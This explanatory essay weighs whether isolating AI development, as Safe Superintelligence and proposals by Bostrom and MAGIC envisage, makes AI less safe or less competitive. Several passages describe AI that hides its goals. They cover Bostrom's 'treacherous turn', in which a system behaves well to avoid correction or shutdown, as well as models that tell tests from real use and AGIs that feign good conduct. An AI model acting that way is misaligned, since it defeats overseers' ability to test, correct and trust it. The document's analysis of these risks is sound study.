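# Does isolating AI development from the economy and society make AI less safe or less competitive?

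## What it means to isolate AI development

Most companies that build advanced artificial intelligence sell it while they are still improving it. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. Any of them could complain about the system, find a new use for it or leave. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in June 2024, has no such users. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said in 2024 that SSI planned to sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds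 human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

Isolating AI development means keeping a project or its systems away from some or all of customers, markets, outside researchers, the internet and the public. SSI is an example. OpenAI is closer to the opposite, integration, which means building AI while people use it, pay for it, criticise it and reveal its failures. Those who favour isolation hope that it will contain mistakes and keep sales targets from distorting the work. Critics argue that isolated systems would be less safe, because they miss the correction that real use brings, and that isolated projects would lose to rivals who earn money and learn from customers. Both criticisms are hard to judge without knowing what a project has cut itself off from.

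### Five things a project can close off

A project can isolate its researchers, as the Manhattan Project did at Los Alamos, where physicists lived behind a fence and censors read their mail. AI companies do little of this. Their staff live in the same few cities and take what they know with them when they change employers. In 2025, for example, Daniel Gross left his job as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) for Meta.

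Secrecy is much more common, even among companies with millions of customers. A developer can withhold its training data, methods, test results and model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most leading models. They accept that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information, but doing so leaves independent researchers with less to study.

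The AI system itself can also be isolated. An AI agent, a model set up to pursue goals with little supervision, usually has tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. Its developer can remove these tools or run the model on machines with no internet connection. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for preventing disasters caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. They considered confinement one of the more promising ideas for the medium term.

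A project can also operate without a product, which is easy to confuse with having no connections. A developer can deploy a model externally, for customers or the public, or internally, for only its own staff and systems. A model that isn't for sale may still write the company's software every day, with access to machines that customers never use.

An AI project that sells nothing still depends on the market, because it has to pay for computers and its funders can apply pressure. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says its business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures, but its backers may be less patient than that suggests. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an estimate that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested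 in SSI after a rare look at the company's guarded research, and that its chips would raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. Globes thought SSI's chip purchases would probably repay NVIDIA's investment.

The table below compares four AI efforts on these five kinds of isolation. "Open" means in contact with outsiders or, for money, reliant on sales. OpenAI has two rows because a firm can sell one model and hold back another. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention an unreleased OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. Apertus is a language model from Swiss public universities, which publish its weights, data and methods.

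| Project | Researchers | Knowledge | System's connections | Product | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Open | Mostly closed | Open, with web access | Open | Open: sales, plus investors |
| OpenAI's experimental mathematics model, 2025 | Open | Mostly closed | Closed under contest conditions | Closed | Open: the same company's sales and investors |
| SSI, July 2026 | Open | Closed, with an exception for an investor | Not public | Closed | Closed to sales, open to investors |
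| Apertus | Open | Open | Open: anyone can download and connect it | Open | Closed to sales: public funds |

SSI and Apertus both operate without sales revenue, but unlike SSI, almost nothing about Apertus is secret. An argument against "isolated AI" therefore tends to apply to only one or two kinds of isolation. For example, someone worried about the lack of user feedback has reason to want a product but no particular reason to want published weights.

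The columns affect one another. When a company sells access to a model, a rival can train another model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but a company with customers will still struggle to keep all its knowledge private.

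### How a model is made, and where society enters

Whether isolating AI development does any harm depends on what outsiders were contributing to it. Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training adjusts them slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. Bengio and colleagues divide model development into stages, which overlap in practice.

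Developers first collect examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of these examples. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so it acquires broad information about language and the world. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

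Even a very secretive laboratory trains its models on text that millions of people wrote, so hardly anyone proposes to isolate a model from human culture altogether. But the influence goes only from society to the model, because the people who wrote the text were not reacting to anything the model did.

Later training makes the model useful for particular purposes. Developers show it good examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human judgement. Raters typically compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a separate program learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that this program scores highly. The reward can also come from an objective check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct.

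A closed laboratory can hire people to rate a model's advice, though they do not have to live with the results of following it. Automatic checks need even less from outside. This matters more than it used to because Bengio and colleagues find that gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Their finding weakens the idea that progress in mathematics and programming needs customers. It is less relevant to qualities that no program can check, such as whether medical advice suited the person who followed it.

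Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, add components such as filters that block harmful content, and put the system to use. After release, people respond to the model itself. Users complain and show by their behaviour what works, and the developer makes corrections, often by further training.

The value of users' responses depends on how good the earlier tests were. A laboratory without users would miss nothing that bears on safety only if its tests were a perfect substitute for real use, and tests are far from that. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Users don't necessarily fill this gap, because a customer may never notice a subtle fault, or may even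 like it.

Release also brings in revenue. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and sales are one way to pay for the chips. SSI's tenfold expansion shows that investors can pay instead, at least for a while. So a project without customers gives up the reactions of people who use the model in earnest and the income they bring, but it still has human text, hired raters and automatic checks.

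### Less safe, or merely slower?

The claim that isolation makes AI systems less safe rests mainly on the loss of those reactions. The claim that isolation makes a project fall behind rests on both the lost income and the lost reactions, since a complaint can improve a product as well as expose a danger. Evidence for one claim will therefore sometimes support the other, but either can be true alone. A rich government could give a secret project all the chips it wanted and leave it with nobody to find its faults. A small laboratory could have excellent outside inspectors and a very safe model but run out of money because it sold nothing.

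An older argument, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, shows how integration could make AI more competitive without making people safer. The writer J. Storrs Hall reasoned that an AGI would be unwise to spend its resources on improving itself in isolation. By ordinary economics, it should do what it is good at and trade for the rest, or society at large would leave it behind. This applies to a machine the same argument made about companies, that isolated developers fall behind. But a community of AGIs trading with one another could improve very quickly together and leave humans behind.

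The right response to isolation depends on whether it makes AI less safe, less competitive, both or neither. If it does neither, a developer who sees some benefit in isolation may as well go ahead, and governments have little reason to discourage it. If it does both, isolated projects are dangerous but also tend to lose to their competitors, which partly reduces the need for regulation. The sensible course is then to favour building AI in contact with society and to deal with whatever harms that contact brings.

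The mixed cases are harder to deal with. If isolated projects are less safe but keep pace, the market will not eliminate them, and outsiders may learn of a danger late. This is an argument for disclosure rules, outside testing and limits on what a developer may do with a model in-house. If isolated projects are at least as safe but slower, urging careful developers to isolate themselves would give less careful ones the lead. The problem would be competitive pressure, meaning the money, talent or position a developer expects to lose by being slower or more cautious than its rivals. Isolation would then need public money in place of sales, or an agreement that slowed everyone down.

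### What "safe" can mean

People who argue about whether isolation makes AI less safe often have different dangers in mind. When Sutskever started SSI, he said he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Internet companies usually call content moderation "trust and safety". A product team that blocks abusive requests and a laboratory that worries about losing control of its own system can both sincerely say they put safety first.

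One danger is that people will misuse a working model for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. The most straightforward advantage of isolation is that outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, although its owners or a thief still can. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Giving a model only to selected users is milder than isolation and reduces the same risk. Misuse is hardest to prevent when a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Apertus, the most open project in the table, therefore has the least control over what people do with its model.

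Safety also depends on society's readiness, because even a model that behaves perfectly and is never used by criminals could do damage if it arrived suddenly and nobody had planned for it. Bengio and colleagues list effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions among the risks of wide use, and they describe ways to absorb shocks, such as stronger infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content. Developers who practise iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, hope to give society time to learn. Isolation looks weak here, since it is hard for people to prepare for systems they have never seen. But use also brings some of the harm it is supposed to prepare people for, as early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

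Some writers would rely mainly on society's readiness for AI. The economist Robin Hanson, whose proposal Sotala and Yampolskiy review, favours a legal order that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding, so that people could worry less about what AGIs want and more about whether they respect property. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this is enough. An AGI with the wrong goals might pretend to behave well while it learns to live in society. A sufficiently clever one could respect everyone's property and still talk people into a series of ruinous trades. Enforcement would ultimately require AGIs that reliably held the right values, which is the problem the legal order was meant to make less pressing. The proposal also depends on AI overtaking humans slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

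That leaves the model's own behaviour, where failures range from invented facts and faulty code to a system that escapes anyone's control. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "safe AGI" in this sense, to mean AGIs that respect human values, or at least the basic ones that nearly everyone shares, such as that destroying humanity would be bad. The effect of isolation is most in doubt here, because containment limits the damage a badly behaved model can do but may make the bad behaviour harder to find.

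Sotala and Yampolskiy add that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe. There must also be a way to ensure that most of the others are safe, or to prevent them from doing considerable harm. This makes the objection that isolated development falls behind relevant again, because a laboratory could solve the whole safety problem in isolation and the world could still be in danger from whoever finished first.

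## The case for isolation

One way to stop a careless project from finishing first is to permit only one project and close it to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a project in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most people who favour isolation today want something milder. Some fear an error that nobody could undo. Others think that selling AI spoils the research, or that an economy full of AI will gradually stop needing people. Isolation helps with some of these worries much more than with others.

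### An error that nobody could undo

Bostrom imagined a tightly controlled AI project sponsored by many countries. Its scientists might have to live in physical isolation until they finished, with a single, carefully vetted channel to the outside world. The immediate purpose was secrecy, because a leak could help a less careful rival. Bostrom thought the necessary security was almost out of reach in 2014, but that better surveillance and lie detection might make it feasible later in the century. He also pointed out that a widely sponsored project could have a small staff. In principle, all of humanity could have a say in its aims through the United Nations while one scientist did the work.

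An isolated project would learn very little from the outside world. On Bostrom's view, this matters less than it seems, because trial and error is not much help in controlling a superintelligence. Engineers can learn from failures that they notice and survive, and a superintelligence with bad goals might not give them any. While it was still weak, it would have a reason to behave well, since its developers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would act on its real goals only when nobody could stop it, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a long record of good behaviour proves little, whether in a laboratory or among millions of users, and the first clear failure could leave no chance to correct it. Safety would then depend on solving the problem in advance, and researchers can work on that in isolation.

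In *Superintelligence*, a 2015 review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel read Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel, who thought Bostrom exaggerated the danger, read Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as reaching the same conclusion more bluntly, that it may be best for a small elite to develop advanced AI in secret.

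Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis later proposed an institution along these lines in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it jointly, keep it highly secure, share the benefits and enforce a ban on all other advanced AI development. Companies could keep building narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The ban is essential to the plan because isolating one project does not restrain the others. But Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not discuss whether governments would agree to a ban or what rules would enforce it.

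One objection to isolation is that other technologies became safer because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Ilya Sutskever in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel could not think of another engineering discipline in which people had made the product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. His examples were aeroplanes, which crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and Linux, in which bugs are now much harder to find.

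Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can reply that, unlike a plane crash, an AI failure might leave no one alive to investigate it, and the AI might mislead any investigators. This reply is weak for the ordinary faults of today's models, such as invented facts and bad code, which people can see and survive, but it is stronger for a system that could do irreversible damage. So the disagreement is largely about whether dangerous behaviour will appear in small, survivable forms first. If it will, a closed project misses many chances to notice it, but if a capable system would hide it, ordinary use would make the system seem safer than it is.

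### Closing the door late

Bostrom has since recommended something quite different in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, so waiting also leads to deaths. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

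Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research is lowering the risk. Bostrom lets the risk start at p₀ and fall at a continuous rate r. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after it. Life expectancy is then highest after a wait of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or with no wait at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about seven years, after which the risk is still around 10%. If research removes 90% a year, 20 months are enough to bring the risk down to 1%. If research removes only 1% a year, the best choice on these assumptions is to launch immediately, because people would die faster than the odds improved.

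The pace of safety research therefore matters a great deal, and Bostrom expects it to vary. Before the final system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Once it exists, they can run it in a constrained environment, probe how it fails, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with the safety work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, until the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the final system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release.

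Isolation therefore has a smaller role than it had in 2014. The finished system would be confined for a period, but the model doesn't require its developers to live in isolation or to avoid selling weaker systems along the way. One way a long halt to AI development could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that the world would have no chance to learn from weaker AI and adapt to it. He also warns that a halt that exempts national security could push the work into the military, with less transparency and perhaps less competent safety work. That is a serious worry about any closed, state-run project, including the kind he once described.

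Bostrom's 2026 paper addresses a narrower question than his earlier work, so it does not necessarily mean he has abandoned his earlier view. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who gives weight to everyone who might ever live sees more to lose from extinction and would usually accept a longer wait. Bostrom also says that his models do not, by themselves, support any particular policy.

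Bostrom's older argument exposes a weakness in his newer advice. In one version of the model, researchers repeatedly test the finished system, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. A system that was hiding its goals would fail less often. The treacherous turn is therefore a problem for confinement as well as for public release, unless researchers can examine the system's internals and learn something that its behaviour does not reveal. Rivals may also not allow enough time for a pause. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates the current lead at a few months.

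### Research without customers

SSI's founders isolated it for a different reason, to keep sales from affecting research. Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, took part in removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. According to Globes, the quarrel was ideological, with Sutskever wanting to limit the models and prevent dangerously fast development and Altman wanting a profit-oriented company. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

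In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence called itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it would build superintelligence without selling lesser products on the way. It promised to avoid the distraction of management overhead and product cycles. It still planned to advance its systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which it called scaling "in peace".

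In the 2025 interview, Sutskever gave Patel two explanations of how customers could get in the way of good research. One is that developers want impressive test scores when they release a model, so they design training exercises that resemble the tests. He thought this might explain why models that passed hard tests still made silly mistakes at work. For example, a user would ask a model to fix a bug, the model would introduce a second bug, and when the user complained it would bring back the first. Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who does very well after 100. If developers treat safety tests in the same way, scores on those tests will also be weaker evidence than they seem.

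Sutskever's other explanation is that companies prefer to add data and computing power to a known recipe because the gains are fairly predictable, which makes it a lower-risk investment than original research. As a result, he argued, everyone started doing the same thing, and there were soon more companies than ideas. He expected the common recipe to improve for a while and then stall, although no stall was visible by December 2026.

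Sutskever thought the missing idea had to do with generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. People are far better at this than models. He suggested that unreliable generalisation might also be part of why it is hard to give AI human values. If so, research that the market neglects could make AI both more capable and safer. But this is his hypothesis about what SSI might find, and outsiders cannot assess it without published research.

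#### Can a company without sales afford to compete?

Sutskever disputes the most direct objection, that SSI cannot afford the experiments. SSI had raised $3 billion by November 2025, much less than its rivals, but he said that they used much of their computing power to run models for customers. They also needed engineers and salespeople, their researchers had to spend time on product features, and they split what remained among many kinds of work. If a rival has ten times SSI's computing power, uses 80% of it to serve customers and divides the rest equally among four lines of research, each line gets half as much as SSI could put behind one idea.

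The real numbers may be less favourable. Patel pointed to public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers, which is more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that it depends on how the money is used, and that showing that a new idea works doesn't require the largest computer. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped to create in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, used at most 64.

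But a small experiment may not show whether an idea will work at a larger scale. As Patel observed, researchers came to rely on the transformer because it kept working as they scaled it up. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas has to find out which of them will do the same. Sutskever seems to have reached that stage in July 2026, when he said, according to SiliconANGLE, that SSI had research worth scaling up and that a big NVIDIA computer would let it do so. His remark fits his claim that a small laboratory can find ideas with limited computing power, but it also suggests that SSI could not develop them without far more.

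#### Who pays instead

SSI has had little trouble raising money so far. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had joined its backers. A $2 billion round that year valued SSI at $32 billion, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

NVIDIA also invested in SSI in July 2026. SSI expected its computing power to grow tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). NVIDIA did not disclose the amount it invested, but Verdict relayed a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. SSI had more than 50 employees by August, according to Globes.

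Investors who are willing to wait for years are the best evidence for the second argument, unless they start to apply the same pressure that customers would have. SSI says its investors agreed to fund a single distant goal, and for two years they did fund research with nothing to sell. Globes published an unsourced estimate that some of them have grown impatient, which would weaken SSI's claim if it is right.

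Suppliers and competitors can apply pressure too. SSI had mainly used Google's chips before the deal with NVIDIA, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an investor in SSI, a supplier to it and a developer of rival models. NVIDIA had a commercial reason for the deal, which helps it fend off Google as a rival chip supplier. Neither relationship need distort SSI's research, but the lab's independence depends partly on companies with large interests in how AI develops.

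A laboratory that sells nothing still has to keep people who could get rich elsewhere. While SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that he refused but that Gross in some sense said yes. Gross was the only person at SSI to join Meta, and the move gave him money he could use soon.

#### A straight shot with a gradual ending

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe." He still saw merit in it, because companies in the market have to make difficult trade-offs that a laboratory can avoid by staying out until it is ready. But he gave two reasons to change the plan. The first was that the work might take a long time, as he guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The second was that he thought it valuable for the world to see powerful AI, because seeing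 what AI does is very different from reading an essay about what it will do.

Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He believed that even most people who work on AI cannot really imagine how powerful it will be. He predicted that once people can see its power, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act. If seeing powerful AI does make people careful, a company that hides it delays everyone else's caution.

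He also said that even a straight shot would end in gradual release, and that the only question was what a company should release first. He compared the first superintelligence to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

This answers part of Patel's objection about aeroplanes and Linux, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use isolation to contain mistakes. If a system keeps learning after release, like the 15-year-old who becomes a doctor, its behaviour can change after its developers have finished testing it. SSI would need a way to check the system as it learns, and much of what it learns would come from the society SSI had isolated it from.

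#### The model that did not appear

In August 2026 several people suggested that SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund, Atreides, has invested in SSI, made the most specific claim. He said on a podcast early in the month that SSI would launch the model in August, and Globes reported on 26 August that he expected the launch by early the following week. Sutskever said nothing, and there was still no sign of a launch in early December.

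The other clues were weaker. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model release of the year, but he did not name the model. 机器之心 connected his post with SSI because his firm invests in SSI, but Andreessen Horowitz also backs other AI companies. The table separates what the companies announced from what others reported or guessed.

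| Claim | Who made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| SSI's computing power will grow tenfold | SSI and NVIDIA | A joint announcement of a plan |
| NVIDIA invested $5 billion | Bloomberg, via Verdict | A press report; the companies gave no figure |
| SSI would release a model by about the end of August | Gavin Baker, an investor | His word; SSI did not confirm it, and no launch followed |
| Casado had tried SSI's model | 机器之心, among others | An inference; Casado named no developer |
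| A laboratory outside the top group had a breakthrough in continual learning | Andrew Curran, an AI commentator | Rumours that he himself called unverified |
| SSI's model changes its own weights while it reads | Unnamed experts, via Globes | No public test or paper |

The last two claims are plausible because they match what Sutskever has said about systems that learn on the job, but anyone who had heard the interview could have guessed them. Globes reported that earlier attempts to keep training a model while people used it had led to lost information or weaker safeguards. It also reported that experts thought SSI had probably solved this problem, but that it was far from certain that the company had built a safer model.

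SSI has found investors, but it has not yet shown that a laboratory without products does better or safer research, and its secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out.

### An economy that stops needing people

A third group worries about what happens if AI works as intended and everyone uses it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments can cause harm through many small decisions that each look reasonable, even without a sudden takeover or an AI that secretly wants power.

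The argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people partly because of elections and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, and they need customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs enough people to carry out his orders, so a strike or mass refusal can force concessions.

AI then becomes able to do more of this work, and more cheaply. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to one that replaces them. Competition can therefore move the economy towards having no human workers, even if no one wants that. As wages become a smaller part of total income, ordinary people's spending has less influence on what companies produce.

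The state changes next, because a government that gets most of its tax revenue from companies that AI largely runs has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens more than governments that live on taxes. If AI also does the administration and policing, fewer people can refuse an unjust order. Culture may drift in the same way once AI systems write much of what people read and provide much of their company.

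These changes reinforce one another. Owners of AI companies can use their wealth to gain political influence and win laws that speed up the replacement of workers, while AI-made culture helps make that replacement seem normal. People would usually use politics to fix an economy that was failing them, but their political power shrinks at the same time. They might keep the right to vote long after voting had stopped affecting much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future this way, and that people might eventually struggle to meet even their basic needs.

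#### What if everyone had a loyal AI?

One objection is that people could keep power after they stop working, either by owning shares in AI companies or by each having a loyal AI to represent them. Rich people already live on their investments and employ others to look after their interests.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reply that loyalty to individual users does not solve a problem that comes from competition between institutions. An AI that serves a company perfectly can still recommend replacing the company's staff. Owning property does not fully protect people either, because owners depend on courts and governments to enforce their rights, and those institutions would need the owners less.

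Sutskever told Patel about a similar danger. He imagined every person having an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report, which they read before telling the AI to keep going. He thought this would be precarious for people because they would no longer be taking part. The only lasting solution he offered was for people to become partly AI through brain implants, and he said he didn't like it.

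The strength of this argument depends on how much institutions serve people because they need them. Democracies support pensioners who have stopped working, but pensioners vote, many have savings, and most workers hope to become pensioners themselves. Pensioners are therefore an imperfect counterexample, because their security rests partly on other people still working. No country has replaced enough of its workforce to show what would happen without that support, so the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured its strength.

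#### Does isolation prevent this or postpone it?

An AI system used only for research inside a laboratory takes almost nobody's job. But isolated development usually ends in release. SSI intends to deploy its superintelligence, and Sutskever expects strong economic pressure to use such systems widely unless regulation stops it. A straight shot would therefore postpone the loss of influence, but it could also make that loss faster, because workers and governments would face a very capable system without having adjusted to weaker ones.

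Patel said the change might be quick because copies of one model could take different jobs throughout the economy, learn them at the same time and combine what they had learned. People cannot merge their minds in this way. The model could in effect become superintelligent through its work, even if it never redesigned itself. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible in such a world, though he added that the world is large and much of it moves slowly.

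Postponement could still be useful if governments used the time well. They could broaden the ownership of AI companies, reduce their own reliance on wage taxes or decide which public offices must be held by humans. But they would find it harder to learn which of these measures work, because a country can hardly measure how AI affects wages or political influence if nobody is using it yet.

Keeping advanced AI out of the economy forever would go further, but it would also give up the cures and wealth that Bostrom counts as losses from delay, and it might not prevent the harm. The argument depends on whether institutions need people, and a government could reduce that need with an AI that it never sold. If it used a secret system to run its ministries and police, its citizens would lose influence without any AI reaching the market. MAGIC has a related weakness, because it would let narrow AI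 flourish, and narrow systems can replace workers too. It would also distribute the benefits of advanced AI through member states, so citizens could come to depend on their governments for a share, much as they do in countries funded by oil.

The third argument is therefore a better reason to limit how people use AI than to hide how they build it. Restrictions on replacing workers with AI, or rules requiring officials and soldiers to be human, would apply to a model from SSI as much as to one from OpenAI. They would also be expensive to maintain. Sutskever expects countries to adopt different rules, and economies with rules friendlier to AI to grow faster.

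## The case that isolated systems would be less safe

Some critics of isolation think that building AI in private would make the AI itself more dangerous, and they give two arguments. The developmental argument is that a system that develops in contact with many people is more likely to care about what they care about. The engineering argument is that developers discover faults by watching people use what they have made.

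A company with a million customers might find its AI's faults within a week but teach it very little about right and wrong. A closed laboratory might have the opposite problem, giving its AI patient, thoughtful teachers but missing faults that those customers would have found.

### A machine brought up among people

Goertzel and Pitt set out the developmental argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) while working on OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could read and copy. They called an AGI "Friendly" if it acts with human benefit in mind. They doubted that anyone could guarantee this, so they proposed nine ways to make it more likely, four of which directly concern isolation.

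They wanted people to teach an AGI ethics in a way suited to its stage of development. A lecture on the nature of justice would mean little to a system that had not yet learned to share with its peers. Teachers should follow their own principles where the AGI can watch them, respond to its choices in real situations and explain their reasons. If a teacher seemed inconsistent, the AGI could ask why and perhaps learn something subtle. They planned to have human players teach game characters that OpenCog controlled.

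None of this requires a market. A closed laboratory could hire the teachers, but it would find it harder to hire a varied group. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a wide range of people to train the system in parallel, and a laboratory's staff and contractors are a narrow sample of humanity.

Goertzel and Pitt warned explicitly about isolation in a proposal about self-improvement. An AGI that understands its own code might rewrite it to become more intelligent, then use that intelligence to rewrite it again. They advised developers to minimise how much of this happens "in isolation", reasoning that the more the system deals with people and other AGIs while it changes itself, the less likely it is to veer off in an unpredictable direction. They noted that this approach is almost the opposite of confinement, or "AI boxing".

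The advice works only if the AGI already has a strong built-in motivation to consult others, so contact would help to preserve a cooperative character that the developers had to create by other means. Goertzel and Pitt also accepted that consultation might slow the system's improvement. In that case an isolated AI would improve faster, and a developer who kept people involved could lose to one who didn't.

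Goertzel and Pitt proposed linking AGI tightly with the "global brain", the network of people, computers, data and communications that some futurists regard as an emerging intelligence. They suspected that an AGI's early development "may go quite differently" if it were closely connected to this network, but they did not write in that proposal that an isolated system would be less safe. Some of the benefits they listed, such as searching the web and consulting specialised databases, would make an AGI more capable but no kinder. Others bear on safety, because many people could give the system feedback on its conduct, and developers could use the internet to find out what people value before setting its goals.

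But the internet is an odd place to learn what humanity values, as Goertzel and Pitt recognised. People there mostly talk to those who share their views, often in very short messages, and search engines show them what they already find agreeable. They therefore also proposed building online tools for long conversations between people who disagree deeply. They modelled these on a method that had helped opponents in South Africa end apartheid peacefully by exploring possible futures together in detail. Goertzel and Pitt hoped for a blend of views, rather than an average, in which each side could recognise enough of its own.

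This sets a high standard for integration. A chatbot that answers short requests from hundreds of millions of people has a lot of contact with society, but much of that contact resembles the quick exchanges that Goertzel and Pitt thought unsuitable for guiding an AGI's goals.

### How values might form through contact

In his 2015 review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel supported the developmental argument with a more ambitious theory from *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015). Intelligence is often defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition assumes that an agent with a goal already exists, separate from its surroundings. Weinbaum and Veitas asked how the agent and the goal came about. They argued that general intelligence begins before problem-solving, when a mind works out what its problems are. A baby learning to talk, for example,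 does not start with a well-defined problem and search for the solution.

Open-ended intelligence is their name for the process in which many different things affect one another, become coordinated and form new wholes. Neurons do this in a brain, and people do it in organisations. Weinbaum and Veitas expressed the idea as

Int_t(P) = F(I_t(P), OC_t(P))

where P is a population of interacting agents at time t, I is how closely their states depend on one another, and OC is how many distinct behaviours the population can show. Strangers who ignore one another have plenty of variety but no integration. A crowd that does everything in unison is well integrated but can't do much. Coordination needs some of both.

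On this theory, values come from interaction. Weinbaum and Veitas gave the example of a market where the same item at first sells for different prices at different stalls. As buyers and sellers exchange information, the differences shrink, and a price emerges that nobody set beforehand. They thought an agent's values also start out in conflict and gradually settle, after which they resist change and become part of what the agent is.

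If AI works like this, a developer cannot finish a system's values in private and then introduce it to society. An isolated system would learn from the laboratory while its values were forming. Contact with society after they had settled might come too late to change them much.

The contact would also have to affect both sides. Weinbaum and Veitas argued that lasting coordination cannot develop between two agents if one changes the other but is not affected in return. Current chatbots only partly meet this condition, because a conversation usually does not change the model's weights unless the developer later trains on it.

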